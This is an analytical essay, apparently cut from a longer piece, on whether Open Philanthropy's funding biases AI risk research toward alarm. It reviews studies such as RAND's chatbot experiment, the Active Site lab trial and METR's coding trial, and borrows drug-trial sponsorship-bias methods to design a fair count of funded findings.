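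Twelve teams are too few to show that the chatbots had no effect. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.25 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would be nearly a quarter of the internet-only average. Mouton and colleagues thought who was on a team probably mattered much more than whether it had a chatbot. One of the two chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so the result partly reflects the safeguards of the time. Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this experiment and another like it were more useful for designing better studies than for reaching firm conclusions.

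RAND attributes the funding to "gifts from RAND supporters" and its own income, without naming the supporters. Open Philanthropy was giving RAND money at the time. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records $5.5 million in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million that October. The two gifts total $16 million, the figure in Senator Cruz's letter. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, was by then RAND's president and could spend both gifts as he chose. He put part of the April gift into a research fund on technology and security. Mouton and colleagues thank him for emphasising the importance of research on AI and biological risks. Some of the money may well have reached the experiment, but Open Philanthropy had not earmarked it for that.

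Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records another $6 million of support in August 2024, months after the reassuring report came out. Matheny assigned the money to the centre whose director had overseen the research portfolio that included the experiment.

The experiment used chatbots from summer 2023, and Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured how far those models were from being useful to an attacker. By December 2025, Brent and McKelvey, also writing for RAND, had concluded that newer models increased the risk. They called for benchmarks that test whether a model can guide someone through the most important elements of an attack. RAND had Open Philanthropy's support before both papers, so better models are a simpler explanation for the change in findings than the funding.

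### Two trials with other donors

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work instead of planning. This was the Active Site trial whose results FRI's forecasters tried to predict. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked independently on five tasks that stood in for a difficult laboratory procedure. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks.

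| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Experts' and superforecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people succeeded, four with AI and five without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

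In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study from the same month, access to AI helped novices much more with work done on a computer, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two results are compatible, since a model can supply an answer on a screen but can't do the manual work. Hong and colleagues also warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them were improving.

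Hong and colleagues thank the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation for funding the trial, so it doesn't count as Open Philanthropy-funded research. It is easy to misattribute to Open Philanthropy because FRI, which produced forecasts about the trial, is an Open Philanthropy grantee. The trial's actual funding could be a different source of bias, because leading AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum and stood to benefit from a reassuring result. Hong and colleagues consulted the donors about the design but gave them no authority over it. They also registered the trial before it began and fixed their analysis plan before learning which participants had used AI.

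*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

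These conditions were hard for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years, so they often had relevant information that the AI lacked. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues said that AI might well speed up work on small new projects, and that better models might reverse the result even on large ones.

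Later evidence is mixed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that METR's February 2026 follow-up found a much weaker effect among newly recruited programmers. METR called this "very weak evidence" because of selection effects, which are hard to avoid because people who rely on AI may not join a trial that could forbid it. The review also describes data on 22,000 developers up to May 2026, in which individual output had risen, but code review time and the number of bugs had grown several times faster. The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools in one demanding setting, so it is a poor guide to the effect of later tools.

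Becker and colleagues name no funder in their acknowledgements. METR says in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that its first large institutional funding came through that project, a philanthropic initiative whose supporters include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. METR's list of supporters does not mention Open Philanthropy under either name. The list ends with "many others", so a smaller gift is possible, but anyone who wants to count the trial as Open Philanthropy-funded would need evidence of one.

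The closest financial connection is through METR's former parent, the Alignment Research Center. Open Philanthropy lists two general-support grants to the center, worth $265,000 and $1.25 million. The larger grant was for two years, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. METR was becoming a separate organisation by the end of 2023, and the trial tested tools from February to June 2025, so these grants probably did not fund it. There were also personal, non-financial ties that may have spread a shared outlook. Karnofsky was an unpaid adviser, according to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*, and Cotra commented on a draft of the paper and now works at METR.

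### Grants to measure what AI can do

Open Philanthropy recommended $863,143 for a project led by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, to build a benchmark of how well AI can do AI research and development. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. The grant is good evidence that public doubts about rapid change did not disqualify an applicant. It does not show that Open Philanthropy funded the pair's essay *AI as Normal Technology*; a separate funding record would be needed to establish that.

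A benchmark also doesn't count as a low result in itself, because AI may do badly on it at first and much better a year later, as it did on the MATH problems. Still, benchmarks are a fairly neutral choice for a funder worried about AI risk, because their makers have a result to report whether AI succeeds or fails.

The money came from a call for benchmarks of AI agents on "consequential real-world tasks". Through the same call, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, also at Princeton. The similar surnames and shared university make the two grants easy to confuse. Together they total about $1.9 million, more than twice what Narayanan's project received.

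A third grant from the call could plausibly have led to a low result. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark* records $880,000 for a large experiment, led by Tatsunori Hashimoto, on whether AI agents can generate ideas for machine-learning research. Hashimoto has co-written papers on that subject comparing AI-generated ideas with human ones, including one on what happened when researchers carried the ideas out. A defender would still need a paper that acknowledges the grant and reports a low result.

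### Papers attributed through an institute

David Thorstad's job at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good, does not show that Open Philanthropy funded his sceptical work on AI. He wrote *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) there. In an interview for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he said that he took a research job at the institute in 2020 and that part of the job was to work on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. A grant to the institute would be general support at most, and anyone counting the paper as funded research would have to show that the grant covered the period when he was writing.

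The singularity hypothesis holds that an AI system able to improve itself would rapidly become far more intelligent than people. Harris explains in *Summary*, a short version for the institute, that each improvement makes the system better at finding the next. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis depends on assumptions about growth that its leading philosophical defenders have not justified. One reason for doubt is that improvements may become harder to find.

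As a hypothetical example, suppose that each doubling of a system's ability also doubles the speed of its research, and that the first doubling takes a year. If every doubling needs three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows. If every doubling needs only 1.5 times as much, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. The intervals then keep shrinking, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

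Improvements get harder to find in both cases, so that fact alone can't rule out a singularity. Thorstad presents it as one of five reasons for scepticism and doesn't claim that it can. He also softened his wording, calling the growth assumptions "implausible" in 2022 but "undersupported" in the later *Philosophical Studies* version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In the later version, he is criticising the case for a singularity more than predicting that there won't be one.

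His review of Carlsmith's report is a better example for the defence, because Open Philanthropy asked him for it and he put the risk at 0.00002%.

The same caution applies to AI Impacts, the research group that interviewed Shah in 2019. It has studied how often technologies suddenly jump ahead of their previous trend. If such jumps are rare, AI is less likely to take the world by surprise, but it could still become dangerous gradually. AI Impacts co-founder Katja Grace has also published a long list of counterarguments to the usual case for AI risk, but identifying gaps in that case is different from estimating that the risk is small. To count either work as a funded low result, a defender would need to show that Open Philanthropy's money arrived before the work was finished and that the finding is low.

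## How representative the low results are

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how often research funded by Open Philanthropy reports low AI risk, long timelines or no measurable harm. Both sides argue from examples, which can't show how common such findings are. A funder that has paid for hundreds of studies will have paid for some reassuring ones even if it is strongly biased toward alarm.

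### What a list of examples can show

Suppose Open Philanthropy has funded 300 outputs that take a position on how dangerous AI is or how soon it will arrive. The true number is unknown. Open Philanthropy's AI programme had recorded more than 320 grants before the organisation changed its name, but one grant can lead to a dozen papers or none.

If 30% of the 300 outputs are low results, there are 90 of them. If bias has cut the share to 10%, there are still 30. A defender could find ten examples in either case, but ten out of 300 would establish only that the share is at least 3%. Likewise, a critic's list of 50 alarming papers shows only that at least 17% are alarming, which hardly anyone disputes. Checking who funded each study makes a list more accurate but doesn't make it more representative.

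### How researchers measured bias in drug trials

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for about 25 years. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, and critics suspected that the money affected the results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers could test this because most trial reports declare who paid, and trials of similar drugs are often alike enough to compare.

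*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by the medical evidence reviewer Cochrane, brings together 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies with others, covering more than 8,000 trials. It found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a drug or device worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

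If 50 out of 100 independent studies favour a drug, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies do, while about 36 don't. A drug company could therefore publish a long, accurate list of disappointing trials it had paid for, even though sponsored research was biased overall.

Sponsored studies also did about as well as the others on Cochrane's standard checks for flawed methods, and they more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that these checks could not explain the bias. On this evidence, a body of research can favor one conclusion even if each paper looks sound.

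Companies may choose to test better drugs, which would skew Cochrane's comparison. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same competitors under different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

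Three trials are too few to rely on, so Oostrom combined many such comparisons. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Most of this gap arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was smaller among trials registered in advance.

The size of this effect can't be carried over to AI, because a drug company earns money when its product looks good and Open Philanthropy's donors have no comparable product to sell. But a study of AI research could use the same method.

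### What a fair count would need

The count should start with every AI grant in a fixed period and trace what each one produced. Starting with published papers would miss studies that grantees abandoned or kept private, which were the source of most of the bias Oostrom found. Because the funder's AI spending has grown quickly, a count weighted by money would mostly describe 2025 and 2026, when short timelines were common regardless of who funded the research. Each funded study should therefore be compared with others from about the same date.

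Finding the research that came out of Open Philanthropy's grants would be laborious. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) is a single database entry of $14,459,002 that lists 24 recipients, an average of about $600,000 each. Someone counting grants would count all their work as one item. People can also disagree about whether a grant funded a particular paper. In the discussion of *Thoughts on this $16.7M AI safety grant*, a forum post about Open Philanthropy's support for a university lab, a commenter objected that the grant had not funded the work under discussion.

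Studies with low results can be a minority of the studies a funder paid for but account for most of its spending. This could happen if three of ten studies reported low results and one of those three was an expensive randomised trial.

| | Papers | Cost | News stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low results | 3 | $6 million | 10 |
| Alarming results | 7 | $4 million | 190 |
| Low share | 30% | 60% | 5% |

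Most of the money went to studies that found little danger, while 95% of the coverage was alarming, so a defender and a critic could each cite an accurate figure. The share of papers best shows whether funded researchers lean toward alarm, and the share of coverage best shows what the public hears. The share of money mainly reflects which methods are expensive.

The researchers would also have to define a low result before they read the studies. They could count a timeline as long if its median is later than that of a broad survey of AI researchers from the same year. Work that makes no claim about risk or timelines, such as most of CSET's, would go in a separate category and not count toward the percentage. The XPT report, which has both low and high estimates, would need a category for mixed results.

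A study's results and its conclusions should be coded separately because they can differ. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal research on statins, a type of heart drug, and found that studies without industry funding showed larger benefits. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the other 28. Carlsmith's report similarly gives a fairly low risk estimate but concludes that the risk is worrying.

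Coders should not know who funded a study, because a coder who expects bias may see it in an ambiguous paper. Someone would first have to remove the names of authors, institutes and funders. At least two people should then code each study independently, much as FRI did when it sorted applicants for the XPT. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements after a group discussion.

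High agreement between coders can be misleading if most papers fall into one category. Suppose each of two coders labels 80% of papers alarming and the rest low. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of papers. If they actually agree on 80%, a common measure called Cohen's kappa gives

(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

They have covered only 37.5% of the distance between luck and perfect agreement, so their rules are probably too vague.

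### Finding a comparison group

The hardest part of checking whether the low results are representative would be finding similar research that Open Philanthropy did not fund, because many studies have several donors. Microsoft, Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding shapes AI in science. According to the paper, the funders had no role in the design, analysis or interpretation. The study could count as philanthropic research, industry research or both.

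It is probably best to record how much of the money came from each donor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. Combining the two groups would have hidden that difference. In AI, researchers could compare institutes that depend on Open Philanthropy as heavily as Epoch does with those that get a small part of their income from it.

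Other donors' grants can also affect how much a grantee receives from Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. A dollar from another donor can therefore lead to about one more dollar from Good Ventures, and the funder has sometimes offered formal matching. A grantee with many donors may still depend heavily on one of them.

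The alternative groups also have their own motives. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts the companies' safety papers by research approach, which would be a useful starting point, but companies have commercial reasons to reassure the public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, whose priorities include legal limits on AI. If research funded by Open Philanthropy were no more alarming than research funded by Tallinn, both donors might be neutral, or both might favour alarm. A count would need several comparison groups, preferably including researchers funded by universities or government grants.

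It would also need studies of the same question, as in Oostrom's comparisons. The closest examples in AI are two pairs of studies. RAND's experiment and the Active Site trial pointed in the same direction despite their different funding, and so did the Hypermind and XPT forecasts of AI progress. But the studies in each pair used different people, tasks or dates, and two pairs are too few for a conclusion.

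### How many studies it would take

Suppose 10% of funded outputs and 30% of comparable outputs report low results. Researchers usually want no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These targets correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of outputs needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 59.

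With 59 outputs in each group, the researchers would expect about six low results in the funded group and 18 in the other. A smaller bias would be much harder to detect.

| Low share, funded | Low share, comparison | Outputs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | about 59 |
| 20% | 30% | about 290 |
| 25% | 30% | about 1,250 |

Whether 59 would be enough depends on how common alarming results are without the funding. Suppose Open Philanthropy's money multiplied the share of alarming results by 1.27, an effect as large as the one Cochrane found. If 70% of comparable studies were alarming, 89% of funded ones would be, and the low share would fall from 30% to 11%. A study with about 60 outputs in each group would have a good chance of detecting that. If only 50% of comparable studies were alarming, 63.5% of funded ones would be, and researchers would need about 208 outputs in each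 group.

These figures are also correct only if every output is independent, but papers from one institute share authors, methods and opinions. If each institute contributes ten papers and the correlation between their results is 0.2, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, from 59 to about 165. Collecting more papers from the same few institutes would help much less than finding more institutes.

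Most funded work would not make a usable claim about the danger of AI. Of the 24 recipients in the April 2022 entry, Open Philanthropy listed only two under measuring and forecasting risks. Most of the others worked on subjects such as truthful AI or better human feedback. If one output in 12 made a usable claim, researchers would have to read about 700 funded outputs to find 59 that did.

Research on artificial sweeteners shows how imprecise estimates from small samples can be. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* compares reviews of how sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews with sweetener industry funding had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without it. Reviews with industry funding were therefore 17.25 times as likely to have favourable results, with a confidence interval from 2.34 to 127.29.

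The group of 23 included reviews that did not disclose their funding. Leaving those out reduced the comparison group to ten and the ratio to 7.5, with an interval from 1.07 to 52.37. Anyone counting AI studies would also need a rule for studies that don't disclose their funding, and should report the result with and without them.

### What the grant records show

Existing breakdowns of AI safety spending classify grants by purpose, not by what the grantees found. In October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) sorted the grants in Open Philanthropy's AI risk programme. The technical grants listed for 2024 came to $28 million, and 68% of that money was for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. Technical spending on everything else fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024.

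A large part of that year's technical money went to evaluations, which can produce a low result by finding that a system lacks a dangerous ability. This mildly helps Open Philanthropy's defenders, but nobody knows how many of these evaluations produced low results. 22tom classified most grants from their names alone and warned that there were definitely errors. The AI risk programme's list also omits most of FRI's money but includes all of CSET's, much of which paid for research that doesn't estimate risk.

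Coefficient Giving later put its 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and training at $168 million, six times 22tom's figure. Much of the gap is probably because the larger sum includes security and training. 22tom's figure also left out the last two months of the year and any grants that Open Philanthropy had approved but not yet added to its public list.

The same problem affects more recent lists. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 226 grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth about $400 million, but its compiler did not know the total of the non-public grants. If the unlisted grants differ from the listed ones, even a perfect analysis of the public database would give the wrong share of low results.

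Similar tallies exist for other donors. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for support, with $34 million, or 86% of the money, going to AI. Its author assigned each organisation to one or two causes after a brief look at its website. *Historical EA funding data* combines several funders' grants, and its author had to revise some conclusions after adding more data.

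These records help show how dominant the funder is. Coefficient Giving's $400 million in 2025 was more than three times the combined AI giving of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures. The bulletin puts Longview's giving at about $60 million and Macroscopic's at about $30 million. A researcher looking for AI safety work done without Coefficient Giving's money would have a fairly small pool to choose from.

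The balance between research and advocacy is also uncertain. A former head of an advocacy group, who wants more money for political work, estimated that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Even if that is roughly right, it doesn't show whether the public hears mostly from the researchers or whether their findings are alarming.

Researchers have already sorted large numbers of AI papers by funder. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares citations for papers with industry funding, other funding and no funding. Industry-funded papers had more influence and drew more heavily on recent work. A similar study of Open Philanthropy would also have to judge what each paper concludes about risk, which is slower and more subjective than counting citations.

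### Worried people choose the field before they get a grant

Even a well-designed count could show a large gap that the funding did not cause, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how strong this kind of self-selection can be. It reports a survey of people at a Harvard event about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, a similar question had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Part of the gap may come from differences in wording and from two years of AI progress, but the audience had also chosen to come, which can raise a group's estimates without any grant funding.

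*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worried, or because worried people are more willing to learn them. In either case, safety specialists would tend to be more worried than other AI researchers, regardless of who funds them. The survey did not measure funding, and no published survey appears to compare the risk estimates of Open Philanthropy's grantees with those of equally knowledgeable researchers who have never received its funding.

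A simple comparison could make grants appear to change findings when they don't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that worried researchers reach alarming results in 80% of their studies and unworried ones in 40%, with or without a grant. If 90% of funded researchers are worried, 76% of funded results are alarming (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%). If 30% of the comparison group is worried, 52% of its results are alarming (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40%). The gap of 24 percentage points comes entirely from the different shares of worried researchers.

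The right comparison depends on the accusation. If critics say that grantees shade their findings to please the funder, grantees should be compared with other researchers who were equally worried about AI beforehand. If critics say that the funder picks people who already agree with it, that comparison would remove the bias they are complaining about, so grantees should instead be compared with everyone qualified to do the work.

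Comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed a grant would help separate the two. But according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications, which leaves many grants without an obvious runner-up. The comparison would work best for open calls for proposals, provided the funder kept its scores and released them to outside researchers.

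A commenter on the XPT announcement suggested another comparison group, made up of academics and doctoral students at American universities who work on unrelated subjects and whose time is about as valuable as the experts'. The commenter reasoned that a poll of the general public would be a poor substitute because someone willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is probably unusual. The academics and students would still know less about AI than the specialists, so researchers would have to give them time to learn.

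The most direct test of whether grants change opinions would be to ask researchers for their estimates before they apply and again two years later, along with similar people who never receive a grant. An outside group would have to collect the answers and keep them confidential, since applicants might otherwise give the numbers they thought the funder wanted. The questions would need to cover both timelines and the danger of AI once it exists, because news about AI could change everyone's answers over two years. If grantees' estimates rose more than the comparison group's, that would be much better evidence of influence than either side has now.
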